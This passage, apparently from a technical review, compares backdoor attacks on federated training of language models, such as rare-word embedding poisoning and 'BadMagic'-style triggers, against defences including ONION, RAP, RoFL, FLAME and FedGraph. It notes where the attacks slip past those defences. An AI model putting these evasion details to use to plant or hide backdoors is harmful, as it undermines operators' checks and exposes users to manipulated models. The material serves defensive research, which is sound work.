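Suppose the insertion lowers the predicted probability of the positive label from 0.95 to 0.78 for a genuine positive review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a negative review containing the attacker's trigger. A defender who rejects any input whose probability falls by less than 0.05 would accept the first review and reject the second. The defender sets this threshold from clean data, according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

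Yang, Lin and colleagues tested both defences on BERT against the single-row attack, with thresholds set so that about 1% of clean inputs were wrongly rejected or misclassified. The table shows how often each defence missed a triggered input that the model had given the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Kind of text | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 6.58% | 0.52% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3.62% | 0.02% |
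| Amazon | Product reviews | 5.36% | 0.07% |
| Twitter | Tweets, offensive or not | 55.90% | 0.18% |
| Jigsaw | Online comments, toxic or not | 27.23% | 9.67% |

ONION did badly on offensive text because insults, like triggers, are often rare words. Deleting both makes an abusive message look harmless, which is what the attacker wanted. Accepting more errors on clean text doesn't necessarily help. On IMDB, raising the tolerated error rate from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success against ONION from 6.58% to 8.06%, probably because the defence also removed more words that carried the sentiment.

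### Later tests of ONION and RAP

RAP did much worse in later tests by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, where the single-row attack still succeeded 100% of the time on SST-2. ONION reduced the attack's success rate to 20.32% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.55% to 89.68%. RAP had worked well on tweets averaging 17 words in its original tests, so SST-2's short sentences do not explain its failure. It also reduced the success rate of an ordinary rare-word trigger, learned by data poisoning, to 14.86% in the same SST-2 tests, so a general fault in the method does not explain the failure either. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and operators should test RAP on their own models before relying on it.

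ONION's results vary too. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that the ordinary rare-word trigger still had a 54.73% success rate on SST-2 when ONION was used. Jiang and colleagues adapted ONION to clean a training set instead of deployed inputs. They measured attack success rates of 21.18% on SST-2 and 2.05% on AgNews, with clean accuracy 4.0 and 1.6 points lower. RAP, adapted in the same way, left success rates of 100% and 84.82%. The results for these adapted versions are weak evidence of how either defence performs on deployed inputs.

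Federated training could make RAP's task harder, because averaging and later honest updates can weaken a backdoor, making the model's confidence on triggered inputs easier to reduce. The closest evidence comes from tests in which Yang, Lin and colleagues trained backdoored models further on clean data from a different source. With two rare trigger words planted using Kurita and colleagues' method, RAP missed between 0.62% and 8.86% of triggered inputs. The defenders had to lower the target range for the drop in confidence to between 0.05 and 0.2.

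An attacker could also train a less confident backdoor. If a triggered text received the chosen label with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.99, inserting the defender's word might lower that probability about as much as it does for a clean text. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead train the model to resist small disturbances on clean texts as well. That would require changing much more than one embedding row, so the server's other defences would be more likely to detect it.

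RAP needs much less computation than ONION. It makes two predictions per input, while ONION makes one prediction and uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the full text and of each version with a word removed. A 200-word review therefore takes 201 runs of GPT-2. Even the small version of GPT-2 has 117 million parameters, nearly twice as many as DistilBERT, so ONION would be a large addition to a classifier running on a phone. A news service could run ONION more easily, since it has to check each article only once, when someone uploads it.

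## Defences when the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates from the server, but the median, Krum and Fed-FA need to compare those updates. ONION and RAP can still be used because they need only the finished model.

### How the masks cancel

Suppose three clients want the server to learn only the sum of their changes to one parameter. They express the changes as whole numbers, 8 for client A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100. Each pair also agrees on a secret random number: 37 for A and B, 52 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it:

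$$\begin{aligned} A &: 8 + 37 + 52 = 97 \\ B &: 0 - 37 + 81 = 44 \\ C &: 1 - 52 - 81 = -132 \equiv 68 \end{aligned}$$

The server receives 97, 44 and 68, from which it cannot infer any one client's update. Their sum is 209, or 9 modulo 100, which is the true total. If A is malicious and its 8 belongs to a poisoned embedding row, the server can see that the parameter moved by 9 but cannot tell that A contributed 8.

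Real systems do this for every parameter with a much larger modulus, and can reconstruct the masks of clients that drop out. In *RoFL*'s measurements with 100 clients, agreeing on the masks required only 9 kilobytes of traffic and 24 milliseconds of computation per client in each round.

### What an embedding row gives away

McMahan and colleagues' privacy warning about word-count models also applies to embedding tables. With plain gradient descent, a text classifier's update changes only the embedding rows for words in the client's text. A server that receives the update can identify the user's vocabulary from the non-zero rows, and that vocabulary might include the name of an illness or an employer. A few rare words can reveal private information even though the rows do not show word order.

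Some training settings make it harder to tell from an update which words a user typed. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, changes the rows of unused words too, but so predictably that the server could subtract the effect. If the model splits words into fragments, the update reveals fragments rather than whole words. In a next-word predictor that also uses the embedding table for its output, every row changes a little, though the rows for words the user typed probably change more.

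To find a poisoned rare word, the server has to inspect the embedding rows for rare words. Ranking these words by how far a client moved their embeddings gives a shortlist of possible triggers if the client is malicious, but if the client is honest, it reveals the user's unusual words.

Secure aggregation reduces this leak but does not eliminate it. If a row is non-zero in the sum of ten updates, the server learns that at least one of the ten clients used the word. The coordinate-wise median would reveal less, because it is zero for any word that fewer than half the clients use. Its privacy problem is that the server normally computes it from individual updates.

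### Which defences still work

| Defence | What the server needs | Works with ordinary secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy checking | Each client's update | No |
| Clipping updates | The length of each update | No |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | Every client's value for each parameter | No |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | The distance between every pair of updates | No |
| Fed-FA | Each client's update | No |
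| Noise on the average | The sum | Yes |
| BaFFLe, clipping the global model | The global model | Yes |
| Resetting embedding rows | The global model | Yes |
| ONION, RAP | The finished model | Yes |

The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request.

All the aggregation rules that have stopped rare embedding poisoning in tests need information that secure aggregation hides. The remaining defences are weaker or less well tested. Adding noise failed, BaFFLe will probably miss a trigger that its validators do not use, and resetting embedding rows is untested in federated training. CRFL, which clips the global model, only about halved the attack's success rate, and it was combined with the geometric median, which also needs individual updates.

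### The case against anomaly detection

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server cannot use anomaly detection in federated learning without giving up privacy. With millions of participants, the server cannot ensure that all are honest. To find the malicious ones, it would have to inspect their data or their updates, and updates leak information about the data. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection, which helps the attacker because the server can neither notice an unusual update nor trace it to its sender. They reject medians because these also require the server to see individual updates, and because they make complex models less accurate on non-IID data.

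This holds for the masking scheme above, but it assumes that a server must see an update to check it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that future systems might detect anomalies without exposing clients' data, but they argue that an attacker could still evade detection by adding a term to its training loss that penalises unusual-looking updates. A check that hides the updates from the server can therefore work no better than the same check on visible updates.

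Several protocols now let a server check or compare updates it cannot read. No one appears to have tested any of them against a backdoor in an embedding row, so the assessments below rest on how each protocol works and on tests of the same defences without encryption.

### Proving that an update is within a limit

In *RoFL*, each client sends a cryptographic commitment to every number in its update. The commitment hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later, but the server can still add commitments from different clients together. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update stays within a limit, either on its overall length or on its largest single number. The server can check this proof without seeing the numbers, and it discards the update if the proof fails.

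A proof of length only enforces clipping, so a poisoned row that survives clipping also passes the proof. In *RoFL*'s image tests, a limit of 1.5 times the median length stopped backdoors for common inputs but not for rare ones, such as a European-style handwritten 7. An attacker present in every round reached 50% success on the rare inputs after 75 rounds with digits and after 500 rounds with photographs of an airline's planes.

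*RoFL* treats this as a lesser danger because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part so persistently. A rare-word backdoor seems to need less persistence. Yoo and Kwak's survived clipping on 20Newsgroups when the attacker took part only about five times in 50 rounds.

A limit on the largest number suits this attack better, but *RoFL*'s fastest version of that check examines only a random sample of each update. It assumes that at least 0.5% of a malicious update's numbers break the limit, in which case about 3,700 checks miss the violation only once in 100 million times. One embedding row is only about 0.001% of DistilBERT. The chance that 3,700 random checks find a number in that row is only

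$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{768}{66{,}000{,}000}\right)^{3{,}700} \approx 4\%$$

*RoFL* acknowledges that an attack that changes very few parameters could escape detection, but calls it hypothetical and says it would have to be extremely sophisticated. Rare embedding poisoning already changes only very few parameters. To restore the intended failure rate for a change to one embedding row, the server would have to check about 2.4% of the model, or 1.6 million parameters, which is still far less work than checking all of them.

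*RoFL* also reports what seems to be the only measurement of such a protocol on a language model, a recurrent network with 818,000 parameters that generated text in the style of Shakespeare. A round took 1.3 times as long with random checks as with ordinary secure aggregation, and by extrapolation would have taken about six times as long with a full check of either limit. Each client sent 25 times as much data for the limit on single numbers and 37 times as much for the limit on length. These figures are for the whole model, with no separate figures for its embedding layer.

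Larger models would need much more time and data. A client on a fast machine took 157 seconds to prove the length of an update with 262,000 parameters, and sent 75 megabytes. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so an update to all of DistilBERT would take about 11 hours and 19 gigabytes per client per round. Limiting the proof to the embedding table, the only part this attack needs to change, would cut that to about 4 hours and 7 gigabytes.

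One of *RoFL*'s methods for reducing overhead might also hinder the attack by accident. Clients train in a random subspace, so they can move the model only along a limited set of random directions, each of which changes many parameters at once. *RoFL* used 40,000 directions for an image model with 273,000 parameters. An attacker could not change the trigger's row alone. If it tried to make a particular change to that row, only about 15% (40,000 / 273,000) of its update's squared length would go into that change, and the rest would go into other parameters. Honest clients would also change the trigger's row whenever they trained. However, the image model's accuracy fell from 86% to 82%, and *RoFL* reports no run of this version on text.

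### Checks that other clients carry out

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has clients verify one another's updates. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into secret shares and gives one share of each to every other client. If the system is designed to tolerate $m$ malicious clients, reconstructing the original takes $m + 1$ shares, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. The clients use their shares to check the proofs, then add up their shares of the valid updates and send the totals to the server, which can recover only the sum of those updates. The guarantees hold if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

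The server can choose any check that uses only additions and multiplications on one client's update and public values. *EIFFeL* cannot run the median or Krum in this way, because those rules compare clients with one another. The server could, for example, set a low limit on the change to each row whose word is rare in general text, though this is only a suggestion. This would restrict a poisoned row much more tightly than a limit on the whole update, without revealing which words a client used. However, honest clients with unusual vocabularies would also have to shrink their changes, and a patient attacker could still move the row a little in each round.

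*EIFFeL* trained a model on handwritten digits at 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious. Splitting updates into shares is less practical for larger models. In a round of 100 clients, each client would have to send 99 shares of every parameter, which is about 6.5 billion numbers for DistilBERT, plus the proofs.

### Computing distances and medians in secret

Other protocols run the comparison on hidden data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) uses secret shares to do this for Krum and Multi-Krum. The server tells the clients which updates the rule has selected. The clients add their shares of those updates, and the server decodes the result, correcting errors that malicious clients introduce. To share the pairwise distances, each client sends an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of clients,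 which is negligible for ten clients. Each client also sends its share of the result, which is proportional to the size of the model.

Since the selection rule is the same, this should stop a poisoned row whenever Krum or Multi-Krum would stop it without encryption. With Krum, the server decodes one client's complete update and can read that client's words from the embedding rows, though the other clients stay protected. With Multi-Krum, it decodes only the sum of the selected updates. In BREA, an earlier protocol, the server also sees the full table of distances, which *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) counts as a privacy leak.

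*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several servers and assumes that at least one is honest. Clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a shared random number that nobody knows. The servers calculate with the encrypted values, then decrypt the results, which are still masked, and use them to make the selection. If the mask were 7, the Krum scores of 0.05 and 25.25 from the earlier five-client example would become 2.45 and 1,237.25, and Krum would still select the same client. The protocol also supports the trimmed mean and other rules. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and 100 times as fast as Prio, two earlier multi-server systems.

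Multiplying a number by a mask hides its size but not whether it is zero. If a protocol decrypts parameters masked this way to sort them, the unused rows will still show up as zeros unless it hides them in some other way. The need for several independent servers is also a practical obstacle. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider it unrealistic, since a company training on its own users' data would have to find another organisation willing to do an equal share of the computation. *RoFL* reports, based on discussions with people in industry, that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements.

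Touat and colleagues remove the server and find each coordinate's median by counting. The clients start with a range, such as −1 to 1, and count how many of their values are at or below its midpoint. If more than half are, the median lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Repeating this ten times, each time on the half that contains the median, narrows a range of width 2 to about 0.002. Small committees of clients do the counting in secret and add noise to each total, so nobody sees an individual client's answer.

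If most clients leave a rare word's row unchanged, this search ends close to zero whatever the attacker sends. But it requires a lot of communication. Touat and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 clients, a tenth of them malicious, the busiest client would send and receive 392 gigabytes over ten steps to find the median of a single parameter. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one 768-number row would need about 300 terabytes. Their accuracy tests used images and attacks that lower general accuracy, not backdoors.

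### Adding up small groups

A less demanding compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the groups' averages. Touat and colleagues describe a system of this kind, SHARE, which forms the groups at random. It needs no new cryptography, but the server sees each group's average.

If 100 clients are split into ten groups of ten and one attacker sends 0.8 for a coordinate of the trigger's row, the attacker's group averages 0.08 and the other nine average zero. The median across groups is therefore zero, and the attack fails. With ten attackers, about 6.7 groups contain at least one on average. The median is then typically 0.08, the same as the plain average over all 100 clients. A median over individual clients would block the attack until half of the 100 were malicious.

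Grouping also lets honest clients have more influence on rare words. The median over individual clients ignores a word that only seven in 100 use, but those seven typically fall into about half of the groups, so some of their updates can get through. They also lose some privacy, because a non-zero row now shows that at least one of ten clients used the word, rather than at least one of 100. Larger groups would hide them better, but fewer attackers would then be needed to contaminate half the groups.

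## Federated fine-tuning of large language models

Most of the tests so far let clients change every parameter of a small model, which is seldom practical for a large one. Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, a full update would be more than 13 gigabytes per client per round. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* describes full fine-tuning as the simplest method but not the preferred one, because of such demands. Many federated systems instead leave the original model fixed and have clients train an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

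### How adapters close off the embedding row

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind of adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ in the model, each client trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ its output. $W$ itself never changes. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, $A$ has 32 rows and $B$ has 32 columns, and the two together contain only 262,144 numbers. Clients send $A$ and $B$ to the server, which averages them and sends the results back.

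*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of its adapter for Llama 2 7B as 16,777,216 parameters, or 0.25% of the model. This is exactly the number that rank-32 adapters need for two weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. The embedding table alone has 131 million parameters, so the clients cannot have been training it.

Rare embedding poisoning in its original form is impossible here. A malicious client can still edit the row for "cf" on its own machine, but its update contains only $A$ and $B$, so the edit never reaches the server. This protection depends on what the server accepts. If the server asks clients to freeze their embeddings but then accepts complete models, an attacker can ignore the request. A server could also let clients train everything else and discard any changes to the embedding table, but the model then could not learn better embeddings for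 new names or slang.

None of the studies discussed below trained the same model with and without frozen embeddings, so the argument for freezing them is based only on how adapters work.

### A rare word can still be a trigger

Freezing the row for "cf" keeps its values constant, but the rest of the network can still learn to respond to them differently. A malicious client can train its adapter on examples that pair "cf" with the attacker's output, as in ordinary data poisoning. Training might align one row of $A$ more closely with the vector for "cf", making $Ax$ large for that word, and $B$ would then push the model towards the attacker's output. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so an unrelated word would get less than 2% of the push. This is a simplified picture, since real embeddings are not random and later layers receive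 mixtures of words.

The attacker does lose an important advantage, because honest clients update $A$ and $B$ in every round, whatever words their texts contain. These updates also remove the zeros that made the coordinate-wise median work against rare embedding poisoning. Resetting embedding rows achieves nothing, because the rows never changed. Filters that remove triggers from incoming text can still be used.

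Freezing also prevents a server from reading a user's vocabulary from the non-zero rows of an update, because an adapter has no separate row for each word. The update may still leak information in other ways.

A lone attacker seems less likely to succeed when clients train adapters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, with one client in ten malicious, a backdoor triggered by the invented word "BadMagic" succeeded only 13.27% of the time under plain averaging. With the same share of attackers, rare embedding poisoning almost always succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 tests. The models, tasks and training lengths all differed, so this is only a hint that freezing the model's original weights helps.

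Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately may be part of the reason. If one client in ten changes the matrices by $a$ and $b$, the part of the backdoor that depends on both changes shrinks to

$$\frac{b}{10} \cdot \frac{a}{10} = \frac{ba}{100}$$

while three clients making the same changes would raise it ninefold. The measured success rate was 15.31% with two malicious clients and 72.63% with three. The calculation ignores the parts that depend on only one of the changes, which shrink tenfold as usual.

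### Where clients still train embeddings

Full fine-tuning leaves the embedding table open to attack. *Federated Large Language Models* reports that full fine-tuning usually performs best when clients have enough computing power, and describes a project that used it to adapt RoBERTa, a BERT variant, to legal text. Organisations with plenty of computing power and fairly small models may therefore still choose it.

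New vocabulary entries also require some embedding training, because a new product name or control symbol has no pretrained row. The server can reduce the risk by accepting changes only to the new rows. This would protect existing rare words such as "cf", but a new word that few clients use would still be exposed.

Small models for phones often learn their embeddings from scratch. The next-word predictor that Dao and colleagues trained on Reddit posts has a 50,000-word vocabulary and represents each word with 200 numbers, so its embedding table holds 10 million of the model's roughly 10.7 million parameters. Freezing the table from the start would leave only about 0.7 million parameters to train, although an operator could freeze it once the model has learned the language.

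Dao and colleagues used the phrase "pasta from Astoria tastes" as the trigger on this model, rather than a rare word. The model was meant to predict "delicious" after it. A tenth of the clients were malicious and scaled up their updates. The backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time, and still did so 200 rounds after the attack ended. They also planted a trigger sentence in a tweet classifier, which apparently had trainable embeddings too. They ran both text tests without any defence, so the results show how durable such backdoors are but do not help rank the defences.

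### Four defences on BERT and GPT-2

*How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared clipping, weak differential privacy, Multi-Krum and FLAME on two transformers. The researchers used BERT, an autoencoding model that reads a whole text at once, to classify SST-2 reviews. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model that predicts each token from those before it, on Shakespeare. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the attackers were active from round 10 to 30. The researchers ran each test with 10% and with 20% malicious clients.

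FLAME begins by measuring how far apart the directions of two updates are:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u^i \cdot u^j}{\lVert u^i \rVert \, \lVert u^j \rVert}$$

The server then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points and labels the rest as outliers. The group must contain more than half the clients, and the server discards the updates from all other clients. It clips the remaining updates to their median length $S$, averages them, and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\lambda S$.

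Clustering has to provide most of the protection against a rare-word trigger. Kim and colleagues set the noise multiplier $\lambda$ to 0.001 for next-word prediction. If the median update length were 0.5, the noise would be 0.0005 per number, the same level that failed to remove rare embedding poisoning in Yoo and Kwak's tests. Clustering should detect a large change to the trigger's embedding row more easily than a small one. If honest updates of length 0.5 had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, adding a trigger change of length 1.2 to a row that nobody else uses would lower the malicious update's similarity to about 0.19, while a change of length 0.2 would lower it only to about 0.46.

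The table gives attack success rates when 10% of clients are malicious. BadNet is data poisoning with a fixed trigger, and RIPPLe is Kurita and colleagues' rare-word method. Neurotoxin is a model-poisoning attack designed to make backdoors last.

| Attack | Clipping | Weak differential privacy | Multi-Krum and FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet on BERT | 50% at the start of the attack | 100% almost immediately | Below 10% |
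| RIPPLe on BERT | Over 90% after round 15 | 100% almost immediately | Below 10% |
| BadNet and Neurotoxin with rare triggers on GPT-2 | 94% within 12 rounds | 90% within 17 rounds | 0% |

An attack success rate below 10% on SST-2 is about what a BERT model without a backdoor would score. The defences therefore rank in the same order as in Yoo and Kwak's results, with Multi-Krum stopping a rare trigger and clipping and weak noise failing to. The embeddings were probably trainable, because the server combined updates for all 355 million parameters of GPT-2 Medium. But none of the attacks was the single-row attack, so the two sets of results agree only about rare triggers in general.

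On GPT-2, a trigger sentence containing profanity and hate speech reached a success rate of 68.4% within ten rounds under clipping, and about 70% in under ten rounds under Multi-Krum and FLAME. On BERT, the researchers also tried an attack with no fixed trigger, which uses paraphrases written by another language model. Its success rate averaged 61% under clipping and weak noise and stayed below 50% under the other two defences. The researchers expected 50% by chance, so even the 61% result indicates a weak backdoor.

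Multi-Krum took 27.03 seconds to combine one round of GPT-2 updates and FLAME took 63.20 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the simpler defences. Kim and colleagues expect this overhead to grow exponentially in larger models, but the complexity they list for both methods is linear in the number of parameters and quadratic in the number of clients. Comparing updates takes even less computation with adapters, since the Llama 2 adapter has 16.8 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 Medium.

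### FLAME and FreqFed on adapters

Chen and colleagues tested FLAME on adapters for three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). They also tested FreqFed, which uses a discrete cosine transform to split each client's parameters into low- and high-frequency components. The server clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, using only the low-frequency components, and averages the models in the largest cluster.

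Ten clients took part in every round, four of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned half its training text and multiplied its update by 1.2. The paper gives the length of training as 20 rounds in one place and 10 in another. The table shows how often the single word "BadMagic" produced the attacker's output, which was an insult, a refusal to answer or the wrong sentiment label.

| Output and model | Plain averaging | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
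|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Llama 2 | 70.7% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Insult, Qwen 2.5 | 51.5% | 48.2% | 50.1% | 0% |
| Insult, Mistral | 31.8% | 22.1% | 25.3% | 2.3% |
| Refusal, Llama 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Refusal, Qwen 2.5 | 45.3% | 43.8% | 44.5% | 1.0% |
| Refusal, Mistral | 21.1% | 43.7% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Wrong label, Llama 2 | 73.2% | 79.0% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Wrong label, Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 78.0% | 60.0% | 42.0% |
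| Wrong label, Mistral | 54.3% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |

FLAME and FreqFed gave little protection, and FLAME sometimes made matters worse by discarding more honest clients than malicious ones. For insults on Llama 2, for example, it discarded 60.83% of the honest clients but only 7.5% of the malicious ones. On average, it kept 3.7 of the four malicious clients and about 2.35 of the six honest ones, which raised the malicious share of the averaged updates from 40% to about 61%. The four malicious updates resembled one another, so the majority that FLAME requires apparently formed around them.

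FLAME's success on GPT-2 does not contradict this, because with 10% of clients malicious, a round in that test contained only about one malicious client. FLAME can still fail when there are few attackers. In image tests by Dao and colleagues with 10% malicious clients, it caught only 11.5% of the updates that planted a fixed pattern, and the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Multi-Krum caught 83% of those updates, but the server was told how many malicious updates each round contained.

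The other defences tested on adapters did no better unless they ruined the model. In a further comparison, "BadMagic" succeeded 47.25% of the time under the geometric median and 56.12% with only the noise step from FLAME. Much stronger noise reduced the rate to zero, but the model then produced gibberish. Chen and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum or the coordinate-wise median. Krum failed against four malicious clients out of ten in the 2022 tests, which is a reason to doubt that Multi-Krum would have worked here.

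Recent work on stronger attacks is also discouraging. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates above 99% under six defences, including Multi-Krum, the median, FLAME and FreqFed. However, they tested on photographs, and a quarter of the clients were malicious.

### FedGraph: looking for clients that agree too much

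FedGraph is based on the similarity between malicious clients' updates, which caused errors in FLAME. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates can be more alike than those of honest clients, which train on different texts and tend to produce updates that point in different directions.

The server builds a graph of the clients, connecting two if their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then calculates three numbers for each client: degree, which counts its connections; betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others; and closeness, which measures how near it is to the rest of the graph. The server uses HDBSCAN to look for a group of clients with similar numbers that contains more than half of all clients, and gives everyone else a weight of zero.

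In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the four malicious clients were all connected, but only to one another, so each had a degree of 3. The six honest clients had no connections and a degree of 0. In another example, the honest clients were also all connected to one another, so each had a degree of 5. In both cases the six honest clients had the same degree and formed the majority, so the server could exclude the other four.

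For insults on Llama 2, FedGraph caught 95% of the malicious clients using "BadMagic" and discarded 1.67% of the honest ones. The sentiment results in the table look worse than they are, because the model gave many sentences the attacker's label even without the trigger. Under FedGraph, this happened 34% to 41% of the time, so the trigger added 1 to 12 percentage points.

The trigger phrases were harder to stop in some tests. The paper says that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but "Current year: 2024" still made Llama 2 refuse 15% of requests, and "Discussing OpenAI" made it refuse 18%. When there were three malicious clients instead of four, FedGraph detected only 16.67% of the malicious clients using the year phrase. The backdoor succeeded 34.02% of the time in that test, slightly more than under plain averaging.

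FedGraph's main weakness is in detecting lone attackers, of which it caught only 30% to 40%. If the honest clients have no connections, a single malicious client has none either, and its three numbers are the same as theirs. The missed attackers did little harm in the tests because lone attackers' backdoors were already weak under plain averaging. They could do much more harm in a model with trainable embeddings, where one client can plant a rare-word backdoor alone, but no experiment in the paper covers that case.

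Honest clients can also resemble one another. Four hospitals writing about the same illness might form a tight group, which the server could mistake for attackers. Chen and colleagues tested non-IID data, but they varied the length of the clients' texts, not their topic or vocabulary. Even so, the average detection rate fell from 98.25% with mild differences to 85.25% with the largest.

With 50 clients, a training round took about 20% longer with FedGraph than with plain averaging, because the server compared every pair of adapters. The quality of the trained models is a greater concern. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 352.64 with FedGraph and 255,748.67 with plain averaging. Uniform random guessing gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama 2 and about 152,000 for Qwen 2.5. The plain averaging result is worse than random guessing, which points to a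 fault in the training or the measurement, so the success rates need independent replication.
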